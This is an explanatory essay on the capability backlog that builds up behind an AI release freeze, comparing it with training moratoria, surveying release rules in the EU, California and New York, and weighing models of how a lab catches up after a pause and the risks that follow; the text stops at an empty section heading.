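# Deployment overhang: unreleased AI capability built up behind a release freeze

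## Release freezes, training moratoria and the meanings of overhang

A release freeze is a rule or agreement that bars AI companies from offering new models to the public but lets them go on training models and using them in-house. If a company finishes a stronger model every three months, then by the end of a one-year freeze its engineers are working with the fourth new model, while its customers still use the one that was on sale when the freeze began. When the freeze ends, the company can launch the fourth model and skip the other three. The AI Futures Notes essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that if public capability later jumps, society may be less prepared than it would have been after a steadier climb. Whether a freeze would end in a jump depends on how large the backlog gets and how quickly people outside the company can put it to use, neither of which is obvious.

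A training moratorium differs from a release freeze, though people call both an "AI pause". It bars companies from training models above some size or capability, as the open letter of March 2023 requested. The usual complaint against training moratoria is that computing power builds up during the pause and lets companies rush ahead afterwards. The complaint against release freezes is similar, except that finished models build up instead of computing power. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a post mostly about limits on training, explains why the difference matters. Insofar as companies learn from training models rather than from having customers, stopping only deployment leaves them free to learn how to build stronger models.

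### The stages of a model's life

A company first trains a model, using a very large computation to set its parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) and then further rounds of training to shape its behaviour. Staff then test the model, often with outside help, for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. In internal deployment, employees use the model in their work to write code, run experiments and generate training data for its successor. In a limited release, the company gives access to selected outside organisations, as Anthropic did with a programme called Project Glasswing. Public release comes last, when anyone can buy access or download the model.

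Researchers disagree slightly about how to define internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper (2026) use almost the same wording in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to "exclusively" because it leaves out models that a company sells and also uses for its own most sensitive work. The wider definition is better for measuring a backlog, which is the distance between the best model in use inside any company (the internal frontier) and the best model that anyone can buy or download (the public frontier). That distance should be zero when the two are the same model, but under the narrow definition a company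 that released everything it used would have no internal deployment to compare.

The stages also overlap. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later part of its development. The company then withheld the model from the public for months. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can gradually go from an experiment to something staff rely on every day, without any clear moment of deployment. Staff may keep fine-tuning it, connect it to other systems, or split it into several variants.

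A training moratorium applies at the start of the sequence. Companies keep the models they already have, but the later stages gradually run out of new ones. A release freeze applies at the end, just before public release, and doesn't restrict training, testing or internal deployment. Whether a freeze covers limited release depends on its wording. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, except when the third party is mainly developing or evaluating it, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A freeze based on that definition would stop a company from giving partners a model to use in their own work, but would still allow outside testing. A freeze that barred only general availability would let a company keep serving dozens of large customers.

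The model that engineers use in-house often differs from the product that customers would get, which could slow the release of a backlog. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and with permissions no customer would receive, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. A company coming out of a freeze would therefore probably have to add refusal training and content filters before a launch, but it could do much of that during the freeze and would have a strong commercial reason to.

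### Three things called overhang

AI Impacts warns that "overhang" has many meanings, and three of them matter here.

*Compute overhang* is computing power that builds up while training is restricted and that companies could use quickly once the restriction ends. AI Impacts describes it in terms of what leading labs could do "if they wanted to and were allowed to", and suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. A reader's comment under the post uses "overhang" differently, for the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the amount needed to run it. GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 graphics chips to train and runs on about 8, so the chips used to train such a model could run more than a thousand copies of it.

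*Deployment overhang*, or release backlog, is the part of the capability gap between the internal and public frontiers that a release freeze adds to the usual testing lag. If the company in the opening example normally needs two months to get a model from internal use to the public, only the gap beyond those two months counts as backlog. The usual lag is hard to determine because companies have their own reasons to hold models back. Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers might increasingly reduce outside access for competitive advantage, and that some of the most advanced systems could never be used outside the company. If so, part of any gap that opens during a freeze would have opened anyway.

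The *adoption gap* is the difference between what released models can do and what people and firms use them for. It can arise without a freeze, and a freeze might shrink it, since users would have a year to catch up while the released models stayed the same.

Writers use "capability overhang" for more than one of these. In discussions of business uptake, it tends to mean the adoption gap. In safety discussions, it can mean abilities that exist somewhere but have not reached the public, or abilities that a developer could reach quickly by using more computing power. AI Impacts describes overhang as the room labs have to increase their systems' *capabilities* but measures it in compute, which shows how easily the last meaning arises.

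A compute overhang, a release backlog and an adoption gap each call for a different next step once a restriction ends. To use a compute overhang, a company has to train a model and then test it. With a release backlog, the model is already trained, and the company has to launch it and have enough chips to serve customers. Closing an adoption gap requires changes in how people work, which a company cannot bring about by itself. Based on timing alone, the release backlog therefore seems to produce the most abrupt change of the three, at least in *available* capability.

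### Two yardsticks

Saying how large a backlog is requires a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for general capability. The statistical model behind it gives each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and predicts a score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

so that a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get about half marks. Epoch fits all these values together, which puts models on one scale even when they took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. The index fails in a few ways. It compresses an uneven set of abilities into a single figure, it loses precision at the top when models get nearly everything right on the available benchmarks, and its points have no natural unit.

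The evaluation organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of largely software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs. Estimates have the widest error bars for the strongest models, because the task set contains few very long tasks. The tasks also have clearer goals and are easier to score than most real work.

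A gap on either measure can also be expressed as time. If the public frontier took nine months to advance by the amount that now separates it from the internal frontier, the gap is nine months at that earlier pace. This is usually easier to interpret than a difference in points. Both methods require testing, however, and only the company and those it gives access can test an unreleased model.

### Release gates already in law

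None of the main AI laws in Europe or the American states amounts to a release freeze, but several impose duties that begin at release. AI Futures Notes lists the EU AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among measures that have delayed or could delay public deployment.

| Law | Duties that begin at release | Duties that reach internal use | Status, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most advanced models also evaluations, risk mitigation and cybersecurity | Notice to the European Commission once a developer knows a model will pass the compute threshold; some internal use counts as release | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
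| California SB 53 | Public transparency report, before or at deployment | A published framework that covers internal use; confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Public transparency report, before or at deployment | As in California, plus registration before a large developer may develop or operate a model in the state | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration open |

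American laws on releasing models delay a launch by about as long as it takes to do the paperwork. California's SB 53 requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they deploy a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They can publish the summary on launch day, and can do so in the system card, the technical document that companies already issue with new models. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California law sets no substantive standard that a model has to meet before release. New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern, but it makes registration a condition for developing a model and not only for selling one, according to the amending text on the New York State Senate's site. Registration opened in November, with fines of up to $1 million for a first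 violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) adds that a law in Illinois, SB 315, starts in 2027.

The EU has stronger controls on release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August the Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Used fully, these powers could keep an individual model out of the EU market. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, began more gently, with formal requests for information on August 24.

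It is less settled how far European duties apply to a model that stays inside the company that developed it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market when the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. It also says a developer must give notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be well before launch. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly and think it would cover most models in operational use inside a company. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

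The EU, California and New York all require more detailed disclosure for released models than for models used internally. Kwon and Casper found that the EU's code of practice requires detailed model reports when a model is placed on the market, so for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety process and reports of serious incidents. The California and New York laws both refer to models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made risk assessments of internal models public. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, amendments replaced this with confidential summaries to a state office.

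Under these rules, a company with four unreleased models would owe the public no transparency report on any of them during a freeze, because the report is required only when a model is released. State officials would receive quarterly summaries of risk, but they would not get the underlying test data or have any independent way to check the summaries. Unless the freeze came with its own reporting rules, outsiders could get an ECI score or a time horizon for the fourth model only if the company chose to provide one.

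## The overhang argument against training moratoria, and the replies

Most writing about sudden jumps after an AI pause concerns moratoria on training. The underlying idea is older than any proposal for a moratorium. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a possible "hardware overhang", in which programmers work out how to build a human-level AI only after computers have become far more powerful than it needs. They could immediately run thousands of copies of it or run it at many times human speed, so the step from human-level to much stronger AI would probably be short. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made a similar argument in a 2010 paper on what they called a software-limited singularity.

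Some people who worried about AI took this as a reason to hurry. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recount the argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, a companion to their 2025 book. If the smartest AIs always need most of the world's computing hardware, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of fast-thinking copies, and people have time to adapt. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for moving fast. Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument is bad, and they point out that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which is odd if he feared an overhang. That is evidence about Altman's motives, but it doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

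The argument took its present form after March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bostrom had described chips piling up while a lack of ideas held back progress. In the new version, a rule would hold progress back instead, and the chips that mattered were mainly those available for training the next model.

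### The AI Pause Debate

Later that year the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, yet the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most people expected companies to spend more than six months preparing for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might change nothing. If it did have an effect, Alexander wrote, it might slow progress in algorithms very slightly, because researchers would have fewer large models to test ideas on, but it wouldn't slow progress in chips at all. Companies would then make six months of progress in one jump when the pause ended.

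Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the jump in capabilities after a pause would be the worst part of it. Researchers make a system safe by watching what it does, correcting it and trying again. When capabilities rise gradually, they can use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones, but after a jump they face a model unlike anything they have tested, with little time to fix it. Belrose expected governments to leave chip development out of any pause because chips have many other uses. Astral Codex Ten quotes her as arguing that political pressure to lift the pause would mount as countries outside it caught up, making a gradual exit hard.

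Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, worried more about a pause that never ends. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. The overhang is part of the reason, because a government that can see the jump coming may hesitate to lift the pause and extend it instead, which makes the eventual jump larger and the next decision harder. In Alexander's paraphrase, such a pause would either collapse and release the whole overhang or require increasingly draconian international pressure to sustain.

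### Four premises

Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. During the moratorium, chips and algorithms keep improving at close to their usual rate.
2. The moratorium ends suddenly, because a government repeals it, it expires, or someone evades it.
3. Developers can quickly turn the accumulated chips and algorithms into stronger models.
4. Progress that comes late and fast is more dangerous than the same progress spread over the whole period.

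People who raise overhang as an objection to pauses often leave most of this argument unstated. Some mean only that a pause has a downside, which is easy to accept. Others mean that a pause does more harm than good, which requires a stronger fourth premise, that the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the delay. The delay is the direct effect of a moratorium, and the overhang is a side effect. Side effects sometimes outweigh direct ones, but anyone who claims this should show it for a particular proposal. AI Impacts also notes that some ways of slowing AI, such as making computing power more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, create no overhang.

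### What keeps improving during a moratorium

The sceptics' main reply about chips is that a moratorium would also reduce the effort put into developing them. AI companies are among the chipmakers' biggest customers. If those companies were barred from training larger models, they would want fewer chips, and chipmakers would probably invest less in new designs and factories. They expect the same of research funding, power supply and the number of people entering the field. An overhang would be largest if one input to progress stopped while all the others continued at full speed, but a real moratorium would slow most of them somewhat.

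Proponents of the overhang argument reply that cheaper chips would accumulate anyway, because people buy them for video games and, above all, for running existing models, which a training moratorium still allows. Some of them estimate that a three-year pause would span three chip generations, each four times better than the last, for a factor of 64. They assume that better algorithms contribute another factor of 64 and that companies double their budgets every year, for a factor of 8. The first training run after the pause would then use about 32,000 times as much effective compute as the last one before it.

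That figure looks much too high. Belrose cites a doubling of chips' performance per dollar every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, which gives a factor of 2.3 over three years and 16 over ten. For algorithms, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, relies on an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which gives a factor of about 23 over three years. With the same assumption about budgets, the three-year total is roughly 400. That would still be a big overhang, but most of it would come from algorithms and spending, and little from better chips.

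Algorithms are therefore the more important half of the premise. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of estimates for their progress, from 3 to 60 times less computing power needed each year for the same performance. Whether a moratorium would slow this progress depends on what it bans. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues the computing power used to develop past innovations and counts how many would have been possible under caps of various sizes. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which a slowdown in computing power also slows algorithmic progress, because that progress depends on how much computing power goes into experiments, and ideas may get harder to find over time. The model leaves out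 research labour, so it fails if AI systems begin to do much of the research and labour becomes the limiting input.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because capping the largest training run is different from limiting total computing power. A company under a cap can still run thousands of small experiments, while one whose total computing power has stopped growing has to choose which experiments to run. The first premise is therefore close to true for a ban on large training runs, which is what the 2023 letter asked for, but much weaker for a moratorium that also restricts chips and research.

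### How a moratorium ends

If a moratorium is stable and nobody can evade it, it doesn't matter what companies could do without it. In the AI Impacts post, Zach Stein-Perlman describes several ways a ceiling on training could end suddenly. A government might let it expire, or repeal it after a change of opinion or a "Sputnik moment", when a rival's achievement causes alarm. A court might strike it down. It might end automatically when some condition is met, such as the existence of a safety test. Stein-Perlman considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable, and doubts that a close historical analogue exists. Readers of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* have suggested the naval treaties between the world wars.

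Barnett's worry is hard to reconcile with this premise. A government that can foresee the jump has good reason to lift the rule gradually, which would avoid a sudden change. His argument works only if the government keeps the rule until foreign competition or easy cheating takes the timing out of its control.

Cheating becomes easier with time because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for dangerous training, and smaller runs are harder to monitor. Monitoring every run above 10^26 operations is far simpler than monitoring every run above 10^20. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calculates that if leading developers stop completely while algorithms elsewhere keep improving at their recent pace, a rogue project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would reach the same capability in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would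 need about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly than this during a real pause, unless automated research speeds them up, and thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of enforcing the pause for at least a few years.

A rival that has obeyed the rules can also become a bigger threat by owning more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that both comply with a pause while computing power grows. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years of compliance. Doubling the assumed time that AI development takes at full speed barely changes the second figure, to 5.80 months. Inspectors would therefore have about half as long to notice a violation and respond. A growing stock of chips makes a moratorium more fragile even if it is never repealed.

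### Catching up or resuming

Stein-Perlman's most useful contribution to the debate is two simple models of what happens after the restriction ends. In the catch-up model, a lab that has paused quickly returns to an underlying curve of possible progress. In the resumption model, the lab restarts from where it stopped and moves at the old rate, so a two-year pause leaves it two years behind for good. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

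One way to write the cases in between is to let $C(t)$ be the capability a lab would have at time $t$ with no pause. The lab pauses at $t_0$ for a period $d$ and afterwards recovers a share $k$ of the lost time. Its capability then rises quickly from $C(t_0)$ to

$$C(t_0 + kd)$$

and follows the old curve with a delay of $(1-k)d$. The catch-up model is $k = 1$, and the resumption model is $k = 0$. For a pause of two years:

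| | Size of the jump | Lasting delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch-up ($k = 1$) | Two years of progress | None |
| Halfway ($k = 0.5$) | One year of progress | One year |
| Resumption ($k = 0$) | None | Two years |

The jump and the lasting delay always add up to the length of the pause. Critics of moratoria often complain both that a pause causes a jump and that it uses up the lead of the country or company that pauses. Alexander's summary lists both complaints. Under full catch-up, though, the pausing lab soon recovers its lead, and under resumption there is no jump. Both complaints can be partly right, but because the total is fixed, evidence for one weakens the other.

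Stein-Perlman suggests estimating $k$ by asking how good a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with as much computing power as GPT-4. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, computing power is most of what matters and a lab can catch up by spending more. If it would have been much worse, the research done in the years between mattered, and extra chips can't replace it. A related question is whether a lab could use a hundred times more computing power at short notice without wasting most of it.

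He also gives several reasons to doubt full catch-up. A lab learns from each training run, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also help researchers work faster, bring in revenue and investment, attract talented staff and generate useful data, all of which help in building the next models. A lab that stops training loses some of each benefit. Alarming new capabilities could slow progress by making society less willing to continue, but on balance he expects this feedback to speed it up.

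Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a model in which the size of the catch-up can be calculated. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a lab on its way from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. The lab's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is doing research, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Suppose the lab pauses capability research at month $z$ for $\delta$ months. If a milestone would have arrived at time $t_0$ without the pause, it now arrives at time $t_p$, where

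$$e^{\gamma t_p} = e^{\gamma t_0} + e^{\gamma z}\left(e^{\gamma \delta} - 1\right)$$

and $\gamma$ is the growth rate of research capacity, which doubles every 12 months in this scenario.

For a one-year pause at the start, the added term equals 1. The lab has four times as much computing power when it resumes, so it passes the first milestones at twice the original speed. The final milestone, due at month 18, arrives at about month 23. The 12-month pause therefore delays the final milestone by about 5 months, so $k$ ends a little above one half. The lab makes up the other 7 months or so gradually, over nearly a year of faster work.

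Gan's model probably overstates the catch-up by assuming that computing power grows on a fixed schedule, whether or not the lab can build anything new to justify the investment. It probably also understates the catch-up by assuming that all capability research stops during the pause. Under a ban on large runs only, a company would keep improving its algorithms with small ones. How much a lab recovers is a judgement call, but full catch-up seems unlikely under any moratorium that stops more than the largest runs.

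### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

Stein-Perlman agrees with Belrose that time is worth more close to dangerous capability levels, when researchers have better models to study and a clearer idea of what they face. Smoother progress also gives governments and auditors time to prepare. But he would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay, partly because he is more pessimistic about alignment and more hopeful that research on today's models will be useful later.

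Sceptics of the overhang argument add that an overhang deprives researchers of valuable time only if companies use it up faster than the final stretch of progress would have gone anyway. If that stretch would have taken two years and now takes one, researchers lose a year with the most informative models. If it would have taken only six months in any case, they have little time to lose, and a longer delay beforehand may be worth that loss. The argument is therefore weaker for people who expect very fast progress by default, and strongest for those who expect a gradual path to powerful AI and believe a moratorium would make it less gradual.

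Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the idea that keeping chips busy makes progress gradual. The transition from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from humanity's point of view but quick in evolutionary terms, too quick for other animals to adapt. They expect AI to cross similar thresholds. An AI that needs a large fraction of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms that let a thousand smarter ones run on the same hardware. Since the chips that train a model can then run many copies of it, an overhang of Bostrom's kind appears with or without a pause. They also argue on If Anyone Builds It that people don't learn how to make an AI care about what its designers want just by getting a steady supply of smarter AIs.

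In Gan's risk calculation, an early pause can lower the risk of catastrophe even if safety research achieves nothing. The calculation separates the danger that accrues each month a model of a given capability exists from the danger that comes with each step to a stronger model, however quickly a lab takes it. A 12-month pause at the start adds a little risk while the lab waits with a relatively weak model, but afterwards the lab moves through the dangerous levels faster and so spends less time at each. In the baseline scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 75%, the pause lowers it by 4.72 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it, because the lab is holding a much more dangerous model while it waits.

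Gan's result depends on the assumption that two steps in a month are exactly as dangerous as the same two steps in a year, which Belrose would reject. If people make more mistakes when they hurry, the danger rises faster than the speed, and catching up after a pause could make things worse. Gan acknowledges this and identifies it as the overhang worry. The inputs are also judgements, taken mostly from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. So the calculation doesn't refute the fourth premise, but it shows that faster progress isn't automatically riskier, and that a pause early in the process differs from one near the end.

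### A ceiling that rises gradually

If the danger comes from a moratorium ending suddenly, an obvious remedy is to avoid a sudden end. Stein-Perlman recommends that anyone proposing a ceiling on training plan what follows it, ideally with safety audits of large runs or a ceiling raised in stages.

Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold each year and a government freezes the largest permitted run for one year. If it then abolishes the limit, companies can immediately train with four times as much computing power. If it spreads the catch-up over the next two years, the limit has to rise eightfold a year, which is faster than the usual trend but avoids a sudden jump. If it raises the limit by only fourfold a year, the largest run stays one year behind where it would have been. In that case the law imposes the resumption model, even if companies could catch up faster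 without a limit.

Belrose's objection to this remedy is partly political, since she doubts that governments would produce a careful schedule or keep to it. She also argues that even a phased exit would make the hardware legally available for training grow faster than it normally would. That is true of any schedule that eventually catches up. A schedule that stays a year behind avoids the problem, but it leaves a growing stock of chips outside the permitted runs, ready for use if the rule collapses.

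Companies could put that stock to other uses. Gan shows that a lab that would have needed half its computing power to follow its original path needs only an eighth if it starts a year late, and can spend the rest on safety research or customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes minimum shares for these uses, such as 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Another option it suggests is a limit, which could rise over time, on the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. A simple version would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

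### Treaties to halt superintelligence

Proposals for international treaties tend to do the opposite and lower their thresholds over time. A fixed limit on training operations lets capability rise, since developers get more out of the same computing power each year. By the estimates in *The Closing Window*, a run at the limit after two years would match one using between 9 and 3,600 times as much computing power at the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and finds that they also call for periodic revision for this reason.

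*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further than most proposals. It proposes a treaty that would monitor training runs from 10^22 operations, about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, ban further training of more than 10^23 operations on existing models, and restrict research on better algorithms. Such a treaty would directly weaken the first premise, because less would accumulate while it lasted. It would also be far more intrusive. Carlsmith warns that becoming highly confident nobody is doing secret algorithmic research could require a frightening amount of surveillance.

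A recent dispute about overhang concerns a plan that deliberately lets chips accumulate. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would forbid rapid progress driven by automated research and aim for superintelligence around 2040. Both countries would keep building data centres, partly for safety research and partly to stay ahead of secret projects.

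Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, calls the resulting stock of chips "dry tinder". In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Under the square-root rule in Gan's scenario, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, which is still very little time to react.

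*Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the AI Futures Project's admission that a race after the deal broke down would be "much faster and more dangerous than if we'd never done Plan A". The project wants to keep the new chips from outlasting the deal, through a scheme it calls mutually assured compute destruction. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each would destroy its own chips before the other could take them.

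The project considered stopping AI development, which would leave fewer chips to worry about, but it expects that even a well-run global halt would collapse, plausibly within a decade or so, into another dangerous race. Larsen accepts that building more data centres is wise only if verification works, the mutual destruction works, and rapid scaling brings large benefits, for instance because secret projects are a serious threat. These conditions are demanding, and two of them depend on machinery that no country has yet built. Davidson notes that software also builds up an overhang under Plan A. Destroying the chips would leave the algorithms intact, so both countries would keep that overhang.

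## How a release freeze builds a backlog, and how large it could grow

A training moratorium sets a lab back, and it is hard to say how much of the lost progress the lab would later recover. A release freeze may not set it back at all because, as Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in the AI Impacts post, labs can keep learning from training. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 26, 2026* (2026) relayed an observer's similar point that such requests slow how fast companies release models but not how fast they train them, so the gap between the best internal models and the best public ones grows.

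How fast the backlog grows depends on how fast companies' best internal models improve, which a freeze could speed up or slow down. Companies lose some income and user data during a freeze, but they keep their researchers, chips and newest models to work with.

### From the length of a freeze to the size of the step

If developers normally test a model internally for $L$ months before releasing it, the best public model is $L$ months behind the best internal one when a freeze begins. The public model then stays the same while internal models keep improving, so after a freeze of $T$ months the gap is $T + L$ months of progress. The backlog is the $T$ months that the freeze added to the usual lag.

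What the public gets when the freeze ends depends on whether companies still observe the testing lag:

$$\text{step} = \begin{cases} T & \text{if the usual lag still applies} \\ T + L & \text{if companies skip it} \end{cases}$$

If the lag applies, a company can launch only models that its staff have already used for $L$ months, but it can do so on the first day after the freeze because testing continued during it. If the company skips the lag, it can launch its newest model, but it then has nothing stronger in testing. Once it returns to its normal routine, the public frontier does not advance for $L$ months. Skipping the lag brings one launch forward, but the company tests the strongest model in the backlog less thoroughly. A government lifting a freeze could forbid companies from skipping the lag.

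Two sources help give a rough value for $L$. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models averaged about 5 points higher on AECI, the company's capability index, which is roughly four months of progress if an AECI point is worth about as much as an ECI point. Digital Applied, a marketing agency and so not the best authority, allows six to ten weeks for the final stages of training and testing. Three months is a reasonable round value of $L$ for an example.

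The formula assumes that the internal frontier advances at its usual speed. If it advances at $s$ times that speed, a freeze of $T$ months builds a backlog of $sT$ months and leaves a lasting delay of $(1-s)T$ months. In a one-year freeze, a company that slows to 70% of its usual speed builds up 8.4 months of progress, while one that speeds up by 50% builds up 18 months. Most of the uncertainty about a backlog's size comes from uncertainty about $s$.

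### Lost revenue and investment

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, gives a good reason to expect $s$ to fall below 1. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball points out that companies recover a significant part of a frontier model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release. Competitors then catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the period in which a company can earn its money back. He adds that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American AI companies can sell to more or less the whole world, and argues that nobody would build them to serve only "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access".

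Ball was writing about government delays to particular models, and his point about margins is weaker when a freeze applies to everyone. If no competitor can launch anything new, the models already on sale stay at the frontier for the whole freeze and earn frontier prices for longer than usual. Sales seem to depend heavily on how a company's models compare with its rivals', which would not change during a universal freeze. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its own standards, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'.

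Companies would still lose the growth from selling new abilities. They would also lose the return on each model they finished but never launched, although those models may have helped build the one they did launch.

How much a freeze slows research depends on who pays for the research. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including $19 billion on research and development, and took in about $13 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Revenue covered less than 40% of its spending, and outside money covered much of the rest. A freeze would therefore hurt the company mainly by changing what investors expect it to earn later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed approximately $50 billion to computing power for 2026, about three times its 2025 computing budget.

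Anthropic has more financial room. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, as showing $131 billion on hand. At the first-half rate, that would pay for about seven years of computing. But Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments would put heavy pressure on its margins if demand slowed, and its customers can leave at any time.

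A one-year freeze with a fixed end date therefore seems unlikely to leave either company without the money to continue research. Many of the chips for that year are on order before it starts, and investors who know when sales will resume can wait. In August 2026, a piece in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concluded from Anthropic's building plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power at the frontier, though it didn't consider a freeze. In an open-ended freeze, however, investors would have to guess when the company could sell its next model, and Ball's point about data centres would apply in full. The backlog would keep growing, but probably more slowly in the second year than in the first.

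Companies also have a reason to protect research spending and cut elsewhere. Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that the revenue from selling access to advanced models may come to seem small compared with what a company could gain by using them to automate its own research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is now to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that believes this would probably cut much of its marketing before it cut experiments.

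### Lost user data

When millions of people use a new model, they find mistakes that its developer missed, and some of their conversations become training data for the next model. During a freeze, the developer still collects this data from older models but gets very little from unreleased ones, because only its own staff and perhaps a few partners use them.

This loss looks smaller than the loss of revenue. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they use their computing power, and give a sample disclosure. In the sample, serving customers takes 19% of the total, and only a small part of that, marked as 2%, handles traffic that feeds back into training. The numbers are illustrative, so they are weak evidence about any real company. A better reason to expect a small effect is that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated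 in programming and mathematics, according to Epoch AI's study of whether progress has accelerated. A computer can easily check whether an answer is correct in these fields, so a lab can train models on such tasks without any customers.

Companies may rely more on users to improve models at work that is harder to check, such as giving advice or writing for a particular audience. A freeze would then slow progress there more than in coding, and the backlog would be uneven. When the freeze ended, the public might see a big improvement in software and mathematics and a fairly ordinary one in many other areas.

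### Computing power freed from serving customers

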